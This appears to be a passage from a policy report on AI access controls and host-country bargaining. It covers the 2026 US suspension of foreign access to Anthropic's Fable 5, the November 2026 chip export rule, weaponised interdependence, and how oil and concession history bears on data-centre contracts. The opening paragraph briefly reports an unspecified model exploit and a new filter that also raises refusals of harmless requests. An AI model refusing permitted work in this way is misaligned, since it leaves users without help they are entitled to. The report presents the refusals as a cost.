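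Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company did to restore access. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the US government early access to powerful new models, prompt notice of serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Foreign customers got their access back because of these promises, but no foreign government was itself promised advance notice of the next cut-off.

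The order was probably out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, though researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the product's safeguards were very strong. A disputed report about one technique was enough to prompt the order, so a late-adopting state should not assume that it will be cut off only in a real emergency.

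The legal basis is also open to doubt. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that BIS said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, says it is unsettled whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model hosted in the United States. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. Mayer Brown also allows that BIS may have been concerned only with the models' hacking abilities, and not claiming authority over AI models in general. These doubts offer a foreign government little comfort, because the restriction lasted less than three weeks and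 few courts rule that quickly.

### How the allies reacted

The cut-off came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, met in France. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Gillies and Ma 2026). The European Commission objected to being treated like everyone else. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," said its spokesman Thomas Regnier, as quoted in *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi 2026). The EU was not spared, even though it was preparing to join Pax Silica. Many countries count political alignment among their main assets in these negotiations, but it did not get them an exemption in the first two weeks.

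President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he thought it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). He also promised more money for French AI as insurance, but that will take years to have an effect, and access was restored through talks between one American company and its own government.

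### A licensing system without published rules

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI innovation and security. According to Compliance Week, it directed the Treasury and two security agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days to review a new model. After the letter, cooperation became less voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports both that request and the end of the Anthropic controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

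The framework is not public, and the administration refused in August to publish it, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed as unknown which models it covers, who has been able to see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies in the "trusted partner" programme can use the newest models before the public can, but people outside the administration understand little about the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

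The last of Conner's unknowns is the most awkward for a country negotiating an access deal. A developer may promise a ministry "our most capable model" in good faith without knowing whether it will be allowed to keep the promise. The phrase could mean the most capable model in existence or the most capable one the US government has cleared for foreigners. In June these were different models, so a careful negotiator would want the contract to specify which one is meant.

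### The chip rule of November 2026

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which did not require consulting the public first. Companies already have to comply, though comments are open until January 2027. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, it does not sort the whole world into tiers. It has two main parts that matter to host countries.

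BIS requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt only if the seller files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so a country that is not on it today could be added next year.

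The other part applies worldwide, to data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than a twentieth of the planned Stargate UK. The threshold applies to the combined total of data centres that are networked to work as one. If an operator takes on a large Chinese customer later, the control applies from then on, whatever the original sale was for. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays,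 are exempt.

Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains contestable assertions about whether earlier such deployments were legal. BIS may therefore disagree with an operator that thought it had followed the law in 2025.

The US may penalise host governments as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, or bans on particular companies. This gives even governments that saw chip smuggling as Washington's problem a reason to police it at their own expense. Singapore, whose economy depends on its reputation for clean dealing, responded within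 a day. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports that the government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and that it was in touch with the US authorities about the details.

The rule on remote access has a real security concern behind it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that one company, Megaspeed, helped to arrange $12 billion in purchases from Nvidia, some of which may have ended up in China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Commerce Department runs the programme that promotes exports of American AI, so a minister who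 has a good relationship with Commerce may not have been talking to the officials who decide on restrictions.

### A local operator against an American one

The exclusion for American companies puts the five countries' own operators at a disadvantage. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud company each plan a 100 MW data centre in Malaysia, with the same chips at the same price. The seller can ship to the American company once it has filed its reports, but to supply the Malaysian company it must apply for a licence, wait for approval, and pass on any conditions attached to it.

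The Carnegie Endowment's estimates of the cost of delay suggest that a three-month wait for a licence, if nothing else can proceed in the meantime, would set the Malaysian company back roughly as much as a 20% tariff on its servers. It is not yet known how long licences will take under the new rule, and an efficient operator could reduce the loss by applying early and building while it waits.

The possibility of refusal is probably worse than the wait. An operator that has built a data centre and secured its power, but then gets no chips, has lost most of the project's value. Some banks may refuse to lend until the licence arrives, which rules out building in the meantime, and others will charge more for the risk. An AI developer looking for capacity in 2028 would also rather sign with an operator whose chips are certain. Because chips need replacing every few years, the local company faces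 the same uncertainty each time, unlike its American rival.

Serving Chinese customers was one way for a local company to make up for this. The second part of the rule restricts that business for everyone, but it presumably hurts local operators more, since they cannot fill the space with American tenants as easily.

The host government also loses bargaining power. If it dislikes an American company's terms for a site, it can reply that a national company will build there instead, but that reply is now weaker because both sides know the national company may not get its chips. Deals in these countries are therefore likely to shift from capacity deals towards siting deals. A local company can still take part as the landlord. The exclusion covers American end users as well as American recipients, so a Malaysian company may be able to own the building and the power supply while an American tenant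 owns the chips. But the chips account for most of the capital and probably most of the profit.

The Thai government still controls permits and grid connections, as it did before the rule. It can offer an American company a fast connection on the condition that the company reserves some capacity for local users or helps a national operator apply for a licence. It can also negotiate directly with Washington, as Qatar did. Qatar's November deal sets aside some of the chips for its national company, but Qatar could offer investment on a scale that Thailand can't.

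### What China can withhold

China holds similar levers, though it has used them differently, and its strongest is minerals. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and in exchange the United States suspended for a year its "affiliates rule", which had extended American blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China also agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. China bargained successfully with an input that the United States could not quickly replace and an economy large enough to withstand retaliation, and no late-adopting state has both.

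China could readily restrict access to its AI models, though it has mostly not done so. It has had rules on the release of models since 2023, and Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need only a few additions to decide who may receive a finished model and whether its weights may cross the border. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an official French advisory body, finds that the American approach has come to resemble the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control over the technology.

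Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. Beijing cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, but it can stop companies from releasing new ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives a plausible trigger, the misuse of Chinese models in attacks on Chinese interests. A country that relies on these models as insurance against a US cutoff can therefore count on keeping only the versions already released.

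The American chip rule also limits what China can offer, because Chinese cloud companies have relied on Nvidia chips for most of their AI hubs abroad. New American chips above the threshold now need a licence if they are for a data centre that serves those companies, in any country. So the United States has some control over both offers when a country tries to play a Chinese cloud company off against an American one.

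### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that global networks grow around a few hubs through which nearly everyone must pass, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*. Their examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the infrastructure of the internet.

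The June directive fits the chokepoint effect closely, except that the hub is a few products and the cloud services that run them. The panopticon effect gets less attention, but much of it is already in place. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to detect attacks, and has promised to notify the US government of significant misuse. Operators abroad must find out who owns their customers, and sellers must report chips that go to American companies in the five countries. Each of these measures has a defensible purpose, but through them the United States learns a lot about who is using AI abroad, including in countries it never cuts off.

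The main argument against relying on such power is that using it weakens it. The best example in *Sovereign by necessity?* is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with the United States, because no American assurance could be fully credible. The US controls on encryption in the 1990s ended worse for Washington. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions.

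Several writers expect the same with AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and that open models attract them because no government can suddenly ban their use. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also says that countries may turn to Chinese products. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop the spread of frontier AI. On chips, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and to developers learning to do more with less hardware.

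The argument is right about the direction, I think most readers will agree, but it is easy to overstate the speed.

Galileo began offering services in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, and Europeans still use GPS alongside it. The crisis of June 2026 has so far had a similar effect. Spending on alternatives has risen, but few countries have left their existing suppliers. Five months later Qatar signed its deal for American chips, and Singapore responded to the November rule by defending its reputation in Washington.

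Timing also weakens the deterrent. The officials who order a cut-off benefit at once, while the costs build up over a decade and fall largely on American companies. This gives those companies a reason to resist, and in June Anthropic's work with the government ended the controls. A late-adopting state's supplier may be a better advocate for it in Washington than its own embassy, at least while their interests coincide.

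The deterrent also depends on which customers might leave. American companies would be hurt by losing Europe, Japan or India, so a US government that listens to them has some reason to be careful with those customers. The loss of a country like Kenya would barely affect them. Small countries benefit from this restraint when a cut-off would hit everyone, as in June, but it gives them little protection from a measure aimed at a short list of countries, like the one in November.

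## Does the host gain power once the data centre is built?

The United States can cut a country off from chips and models even after that country has signed a deal. But an older theory of foreign investment, which the economist Raymond Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), predicts that the host gains power once the investor has built something it cannot move. This became known as the *obsolescing bargain*. If it applies to data centres, a country loses little by signing quickly, because it can improve the terms later; otherwise, the first contract matters much more.

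### The obsolescing bargain

Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) restate Vernon's reasoning in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. At first the company can choose among several countries and has money and skills that the host lacks, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has built a mine or a refinery, it can't move it elsewhere. The project may prove more profitable than expected, with much of the profit going abroad. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, until a local company could plausibly run it. At some point the government raises taxes, imposes new conditions or takes over the project.

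Economists call this problem *hold-up*. Suppose a company builds a port for $1 billion. The port costs $50 million a year to run, and the company needs another $150 million a year to recover its investment with a reasonable return. Before building, it will refuse any deal that brings in less than $200 million a year. Afterwards it will keep the port open for anything above $50 million, because closing it would bring in nothing, so the government can cut the port's income to $60 million and the company will stay. Investors foresee this, so they demand a higher return in advance or don't build.

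The company can also demand new terms from the government after the deal is signed. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, points out that a firm with a contract to run a public service can do this partly because it knows much more about its real costs than the regulator does. Which side gains power after signing therefore depends on which would lose more if the deal collapsed.

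### What happened to factories and utilities

Vernon's theory fits mines and oil fields best. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, tested it on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured who got the better deal by the parent company's ownership share, since many host governments wanted local owners. Bargaining power helped explain the results, but manufacturing bargains lacked the built-in tendency of mining and oil bargains to shift in the host's favour over time. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory was not closely tied into a global production network. Where the technology kept changing, the bargain shifted very slowly, and the company's power could even grow.

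Kobrin inferred the change over time by comparing countries and industries, rather than following each deal over decades. A third of his observations came from Brazil and Mexico, though his findings held when he allowed for this. He notes that oil companies regained some of their power when drilling moved into deep water and became technically harder.

Individual cases show the same pattern. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign car makers in Mexico, where the government had the most bargaining power before the companies entered, because they wanted access to its market. After entering, the companies built close ties with local suppliers and buyers, and the government wanted the new technology they kept promising. AI changes faster than car making ever did, so this evidence suggests a host will need its supplier more after five years than at the start.

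Guasch collected data on more than 1,000 *concessions* that Latin American and Caribbean governments granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession is a contract under which a private firm runs a public service, such as water, roads or electricity, for a fixed period. The parties renegotiated 30% of these contracts, or 41.5% excluding telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright. They renegotiated after an average of 2.2 years, although the contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30. In a later update of the data, presented by the ITF (International Transport Forum), the share was 68%.

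If the obsolescing bargain held here, governments would have started most of the renegotiations. In fact operators started 61% and governments 26%, and the two acted jointly in the rest. Operators also did better out of them, as Guasch found:

| Subject | Contracts changed in the operator's favour | Contracts changed against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Prices charged to users | 62% | 19% |
| Deadlines for promised investment | 69% | 18% |
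| Annual fee paid to the government | 31% | 17% |
| Value of assets on which the operator may earn a return | 46% | 22% |

Water pipes are almost impossible to move, yet the parties renegotiated 74% of water and sanitation contracts, usually at the operator's request. The government could not let the water supply stop, and it had no other operator ready. In electricity, the parties renegotiated under 10% of contracts. Guasch attributes the difference partly to competition, because a government that could turn to another supplier had less to fear from an operator who threatened to leave.

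Guasch also found that where the contract capped prices, so that the operator carried the risk of rising costs, operators started 83% of the renegotiations. So a host that gets a fixed price for local computing should expect the operator to ask for more later. Outside telecommunications, governments and operators renegotiated 46% of the contracts awarded by competitive bidding but only 8% of those negotiated directly. Guasch attributes the difference to the generous terms operators had already received in direct negotiation. Governments usually negotiate data-centre deals directly, so a deal that lasts for years without changes may have favoured the company from the start.

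### How oil producers improved their terms

Oil is the theory's strongest example, and the shift in power took about seventy years. In 1901 the Shah of Persia gave William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, the oil rights to most of the country for sixty years, in return for £20,000 in cash, the same in shares and 16% of annual net profits. Saudi Arabia granted Standard Oil of California a sixty-year concession in 1933. Neither government had the skills, capital or tankers to produce and sell oil itself, and neither had much idea how much oil there was.

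By the 1940s the companies had built wells, pipelines and refineries, and governments had a better idea of what these were worth. Venezuela began splitting profits equally with the companies in that decade, and Saudi Arabia obtained the same terms from Aramco, the American-owned company that worked its concession, at the end of 1950. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) compares Saudi Arabia with Iran, where Britain consistently took a larger share than Iran did between 1930 and 1950. Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, but it faced an embargo and other producers replaced its oil. By 1954, after a coup that Britain and the United States supported, foreign companies were running the industry again, as a consortium that split profits equally with Iran.

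Two decades later, oil-producing countries could go much further. In 1970 Libya ordered production cuts at Occidental, a smaller American company that depended on Libyan oil for most of its sales in Europe. Occidental agreed to higher prices and taxes, and the larger companies in Libya soon had to follow. Venezuela's government took about half of oil profits until the late 1950s and 94% in 1974, just before it nationalised the industry. Saudi Arabia began taking over Aramco in 1974 and finished in 1980.

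Mahdavi tested what drove these decisions with data on 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005, counting a nationalisation whenever a state set up an oil company that it majority-owned. In his model, a typical country has about a 1% chance of nationalising in a given year. The chance rises to about 4% when the oil price is far above its usual level, and to nearly 5% for a member of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. It also rises in the year after other countries nationalise, probably because companies and their home governments find it harder to punish many countries than one. After the price jump of 1973, the estimated chance for Qatar, already an OPEC member, rose from 35% to 62% in one year. Nationalisations are rare, and Mahdavi does not present these as firm causal estimates, but the pattern fits the history.

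Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, likewise find, using data from 1960 to 2006, that governments are more likely to nationalise when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. In an earlier version, summarised on the economics site VoxEU, they counted 73 nationalisations up to 2002 and compared each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries could not explain the result.

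Their theory explains why a government might seize an oil company even when it would do better to leave the company in place and tax it more as prices rise. Private companies usually produce oil more efficiently than states do, but no outside authority can enforce a tax agreement, because the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. The government will keep to the agreement only while its future share is worth more than what it could seize today. Unusually high prices increase the immediate gain, so a leader whom courts and parliament do not restrain may seize the company even though the country ends up poorer.

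Whether the obsolescing bargain holds for a data centre depends on how much the government could take, how long what it took would keep its value, and how much it would lose by driving the company away.

### A data centre, part by part

Investors' lawyers expect Vernon's pattern to repeat. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note to clients, argues that the host gains leverage after construction because a multi-billion-dollar campus tied to one grid connection, water system and set of permits generally cannot move. The firm sells advice on this risk, so it has an interest in stressing it. The note is right about the building and the power supply, but most of the money goes into the equipment inside.

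No government seems to have seized a large AI data centre yet, so the assessments in this table are inferences from how the parts work.

| Part | Could the host seize or tax it? | Would it work without the foreign supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Building and cooling | Yes, both | Yes, with ordinary maintenance |
| Grid connection | The host usually controls it already | Yes |
| Chips | Yes, if they are still there | Yes, until they fail or become outdated |
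| Cloud software and closed models | Hardly | Mostly not |
| Operating staff | It can tax wages but can't keep foreign specialists | Local staff could run the site, at first less well |
| Customers | It can tax local sales | Local customers might stay, foreign ones would probably leave |

The grid connection gives the host its most reliable leverage. Without help from abroad, a government can raise the electricity price, charge for grid upgrades or delay permission to expand. On the American figures of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the electricity price would cost the owner of a 1 GW campus roughly $4.4 billion, and no operator would abandon a new $40 billion campus over that. Taxing electricity also works better than taxing profits, since a multinational can often book its profits in another country.

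The building cannot be moved either, but it may not belong to the foreign company. According to Aykut and colleagues, specialised developers often acquire the land and build the power and cooling systems, while the big cloud companies lease the space and bring their own hardware. A government that puts pressure on the building's owner may be putting it on a local developer and the local banks that lent to it, and the cloud company can leave when its lease ends.

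Chips are much easier to move than a refinery. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone Nvidia chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle. An operator that expects trouble could ship them out, if customs officials let it. The host can use any chips left behind by installing freely available software and running open-weight models on them. For a country with no other computing power, a few hundred thousand chips would be valuable for several years. But the country could not easily get spare parts or replacements, because the supplier state could refuse the export licences.

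Software is the host's weakest point. A cloud company can cancel the accounts and passwords its sites run on and stop sending updates, and a developer of closed models could remotely delete the weights or encrypt them so that nobody else can use them. A government that seized a data centre would have working machines but not the service its ministries had been using.

Staffing is less of an obstacle to a takeover than it was in the early oil industry, since most of the daily work is maintaining electrical and cooling equipment and replacing failed servers. The specialists who tune large clusters are harder to replace. Venezuela had a related problem before it nationalised its oil, when highly skilled foreign workers saw the takeover coming and left in large numbers.

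Foreign customers would probably leave first, because they reach the data centre over the internet and can switch to another site without moving anything. Oil importers in the 1970s could not switch suppliers so easily. Local customers might stay, particularly if the law requires them to keep their data in the country, but in most late-adopting states they would use only a small part of a campus built for export.

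### A campus beside an oil field

Suppose a data centre campus and an oil field each cost $40 billion to develop. As before, assume chips make up $24 billion of the campus's cost and lose a fifth of their original value each year, so they are worth nothing after five years. The remaining $16 billion pays for buildings, cooling and power equipment that last twenty years. The campus earns $9 billion a year after running costs, and the oil field earns $5 billion a year for twenty-five years. If investors want a 10% annual return, each project is worth slightly more than it cost.

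Suppose the host government takes over one of them and runs it as well as the company did. The table gives the present value of the remaining income, discounted at 10% a year.

| Takeover after | Future earnings from the installed chips | Future earnings from the oil field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $28.5 billion | $44.9 billion |
| 3 years | $15.6 billion | $43.9 billion |
| 5 years | nothing | $42.6 billion |

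The oil field is worth almost as much in the fifth year as in the first, so the government has time to train engineers, find buyers and wait for a high price. A government that wants the chips, by contrast, has to act early, when it has had the least time to learn to run them. After five years it would still get buildings and equipment worth about $12 billion, but these would earn nothing until somebody installed another $24 billion of chips.

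These numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions are generous about the campus's earnings. Older chips usually earn less each year as better ones appear, and the government would probably lose the foreign customers. But a severe shortage of computing power could keep old chips profitable for longer than five years. It would also make a takeover more tempting, as high oil prices did, and make losing access to the next generation of chips more harmful.

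The reasoning of Guriev and colleagues implies that a host has less incentive to seize a data centre than an oil field, because it would gain less now and lose more later. Its promise not to do so is therefore more believable, and investors should ask for a smaller premium against expropriation. Attracting a data centre on fair terms may then be easier for a country with weak courts than attracting an oil company once was.

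While the first chips are running, the operator would lose a lot by leaving, so the host could make more moderate demands, such as a higher electricity price or some computing time for its universities. Every five years or so, though, the operator has to decide where to put its next $24 billion of chips. If it owns the buildings, leaving means giving up about $12 billion and finding another site with power, which may take years. That still gives the host a fair amount of leverage, as long as power is scarce elsewhere. If the operator only leases, or if sites have become plentiful, it is nearly as free to go elsewhere as it was before it first signed, and it will take into account how the host has treated it since then.

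### What the host has sunk

By then the host has also invested money in fixed infrastructure. According to Aykut and colleagues, a hyperscale data centre (the largest kind) requires new substations, stronger transmission lines, backup systems and enough dependable generation to run day and night. In many developing countries, utilities have little spare capacity and the grid is already weak.

Suppose the national utility borrows $3 billion at 8% interest over 25 years to build a 1 GW power station and the lines to the campus. It has to pay about $280 million a year. If the operator leaves after five years, the utility still owes about $2.8 billion. The five largest American cloud and AI companies together spend $3 billion in about a day and a half, based on Brookings' estimate of their 2026 investment, but a loan of that size could be the largest a small country's utility has ever taken.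 The host now has an asset it can't move, and the operator can ask for a lower electricity price or a longer tax holiday as a condition of installing new chips.

The host is less exposed if it has another use for the electricity. In a country with daily blackouts, an extra gigawatt is valuable even if the data centre leaves, provided that power lines also run to the cities. A country that already has a surplus, or that built the power station in a remote place to suit the operator, has no such fallback. Some American states make the operator carry more of the risk. Texas requires large electricity users to share the cost of expanding the grid, and Oregon has a separate tariff class for them, meant to keep these costs off household bills.

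Subsidies are also partly sunk. Once a government has given free land or tax relief on imported equipment, it can't easily recover their value. Tax holidays on future profits are less of a problem, since the government stops losing revenue if the company leaves.

The host's most serious dependence may be on the service itself, given the switching costs that Leicht describes. A government that has moved its tax records, hospital systems and benefit payments onto one company's cloud, and whose staff rely on that company's models, is in much the same position as the cities in Guasch's data that could not do without water. It may be able to cut the data centre's power, but doing so would stop its own services. A host is safer if the data centre mainly serves foreign customers, or if a second provider could take over the public systems within a few months.

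### What oil producers had that most hosts lack

A company that wanted Saudi oil had to deal with Saudi Arabia, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* identifies this as the main limit of the comparison between oil and AI. Oil companies came for a resource the host had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one. The paper adds that this presentation can hide what the companies take out. They mainly take electricity, which many countries can supply, and a company can decide separately for each new campus where to buy it.

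By the 1970s, oil producers could also sell without the companies that had found the oil, because independent refiners, traders and state buyers would take nationalised crude and contractors would drill for a fee. A host that seized a data centre would have to buy replacement chips either from a supply chain almost entirely subject to American export controls or from China, which has few to spare. In this respect it would be closer to Iran, which struggled to sell its oil after nationalising it in 1951, than to Saudi Arabia in 1974.

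Oil producers also stopped undercutting one another for a time. Governments that want data centres still compete with tax holidays and fast permits, and they have no equivalent of OPEC for sites with spare power. An agreement among them would be hard to keep, because the United States has the largest share of the sites and any member could gain by offering slightly better terms than the rest.

A few hosts may gain bargaining power closer to that of the oil states. Brookings warns that if a large part of the American AI industry comes to depend on facilities in particular countries, those countries could gain "structural leverage" over US decisions, which would be hard to undo. Google's philanthropic arm funded the Brookings project, and the scenario may never happen, but the mechanism is plausible. A host would need to hold so much capacity, particularly for training, that the companies could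 not quickly rebuild it elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates might reach that level if it completes its planned campuses. One large data centre in Kenya or Argentina would not be enough, because the operator could replace its capacity elsewhere with a few months of new construction.

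## Which contract terms make a deal last, and what do they cost the host?

Most hosts gain only modest power over an operator once a data centre is running, so they need to get most of what they want into the first contract. The operator worries that a later government will change the terms after the operator has invested. Contract clauses address both problems by shifting specific risks between the two sides. A host that accepts a risk takes on a possible future expense, even if it pays nothing at signing.

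### Stabilisation clauses

A *stabilisation clause* protects an investor against changes in the host's law. Suppose a government signs a deal when its corporate tax is 25%, and raises the tax to 30% six years later. The effect on the project depends on the form of the clause:

- Under a *freezing clause*, the project goes on paying 25%, because the law of the signing date applies to it for its whole life.
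- Under an *economic-equilibrium clause*, the project pays 30%, and the government has to make up the loss in some other way, such as a lower land rent or a longer contract.
- Under a *hybrid clause*, the government also has to make up the loss, and the contract names exemption from the new law as one way of doing so.

All three bind the host government and its successors. The investor remains free to ask for lower taxes later.

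The scope of a stabilization clause, which protects an investor from later changes in the law, can matter more than its form. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Stabilization in investment contracts* distinguishes clauses that cover only taxes, fees and prices from those that also cover the environment, labour, health and safety. Contracts for public services such as water, toll roads and electricity tend to have much narrower clauses than oil and mining contracts. A government that buys computing from a data centre could reasonably ask for a narrow clause too.

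A broad stabilisation clause could be expensive for the host. Ireland's energy regulator ended its pause on new grid connections for data centres around Dublin in December 2025, as Quinn Emanuel notes, but new data centres must have enough generation or battery storage on site to match the power they can draw from the grid, and must get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources within six years. If a government needed to apply similar rules to existing data centres, after a drought or a winter of blackouts, it would have to exempt or compensate any operator with a broad stabilisation clause.

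In 2003, campaigners argued that the contracts for the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline limited the host states' ability to meet their human rights obligations, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Calls for Bank to uphold human rights* (2008). The main study of the subject is Andrea Shemberg's *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (2008), a research project for the UN's special representative on business and human rights and for the International Finance Corporation, which had helped fund the pipeline. Shemberg collected contracts and model contracts from every region, in industries including power, water, health care and mining.

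Some of the clauses shielded investors from new environmental and social laws, or gave them a chance of compensation for complying. Shemberg's *Investment Agreements and Human Rights* reports that such clauses were more common in contracts from outside the OECD. The poorer countries may have had less bargaining power, or investors may have trusted their courts less. Shemberg looked mainly at how lawyers drafted the clauses and much less at how investors enforced them, so we cannot tell from the study how often a government dropped a planned law because of one.

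Lorenzo Cotula, a specialist in investment law, pointed out in the same year that these clauses protect investors more than the ordinary law of expropriation does. Under that law, a government generally owes compensation only if a new rule destroys most of an investment's value, whereas an equilibrium clause can make it pay for much smaller losses. Cotula favoured exempting social and environmental rules from these clauses if they treat everyone alike and follow international standards as these develop.

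Later research on oil taxation, by Mahdavi and by Guriev and colleagues, found that governments are most likely to nationalise when oil prices are high. Neither study tested stabilisation clauses directly, but a clause that freezes taxes would leave the government with a smaller share of a windfall just when it gains most from breaking the contract.

### Arbitration under investment treaties

An international investment agreement may protect a foreign investor even if its contract contains no stabilisation clause. More than 2,600 of these agreements are in force, and most let an investor from one country bring a claim against the government of another before an international tribunal. They typically forbid expropriation without compensation, discrimination against foreigners, and arbitrary or unfair treatment. They bind the host state, including its provinces and cities, but seldom let it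 bring a claim against the investor. Tribunals usually award money rather than order a government to issue a permit or repeal a law.

Depending on the investment treaty, lenders and bondholders may be able to bring claims, as owners can. An investor can also hold the project through a company in a third country that has a suitable treaty with the host, if it does so before a dispute is foreseeable. A minister who checks only for a treaty with the United States may therefore miss one that an investor could use.

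According to Quinn Emanuel, an investor's case is strongest when the investor relied on a specific promise, such as a written tax agreement, a decree that names the project, or an allocation of grid capacity. General promotional statements and favourable laws count for less. The assurances that operators value most are therefore the riskiest for governments to give.

The precedents come from other industries, and two suggest how a host could safely slow down data centres. Peru revoked the decree behind a silver mine after local protests, and a tribunal held that this amounted to expropriation. Ontario stopped offshore wind development although it already had a contract with the company Windstream. A tribunal awarded Windstream 25.2 million Canadian dollars because the government had done little to resolve the scientific doubts it gave as its reason, and had left the company not knowing whether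 its project could go ahead. A host that pauses data centres would be safer if it treated local and foreign operators alike, studied the problem behind the pause, and set a date for a decision.

### Do rigid terms break more easily?

A contract that leaves one side much worse off than anyone expected gives that side a reason to break it, so rigid terms may not last as long as flexible ones. In 2007, for example, Spain guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for the whole operating life of their plants. Investors put in about €13 billion, and in 2008 Spain accounted for about half of the world's new solar installations. After the financial crisis the government could not afford the scheme, and between 2010 and 2014 it replaced the fixed price with a return set by a regulator. Investors brought more than fifty arbitration cases, claiming over $10 billion in total, and won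 a substantial majority of those decided so far.

Italy promised solar producers fixed prices for twenty years in individual contracts with the national grid operator, but later cut the prices by 17 to 25%. Arbitrations over the cuts had mixed results, even though an individual contract is about as specific as a promise can be. This may be partly because Italy's cuts were smaller than Spain's. In Liberia, a transitional government signed a mining agreement with Mittal Steel in 2005, and the elected government that followed renegotiated it within about a year. The agreement is one of the case studies in *Corporate human rights obligations under stabilization clauses*.

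Some evidence favours rigid terms. The Spanish guarantee brought in investment quickly, and most investors who went to arbitration won compensation, so the promise did protect them. Contracts that run for decades without a dispute produce no court cases, which makes rigid terms look worse than they are. Flexibility can also hurt the host. In Guasch's data on Latin American concessions, operators requested most renegotiations and gained more from them than governments did.

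A host probably does best with terms that adjust by a formula in the original contract. For example, it could charge an operator 2% of revenue while the campus is less than 70% full and 5% when it is fuller. The next government would then have less reason to tear up the deal if the campus became very profitable, and the operator would have less reason to ask for relief if demand fell.

### The Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya

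In Kenya the talks broke down over a different kind of term, an *offtake guarantee*. This is a promise to buy a set amount of output each year and pay for it even if it goes unused.

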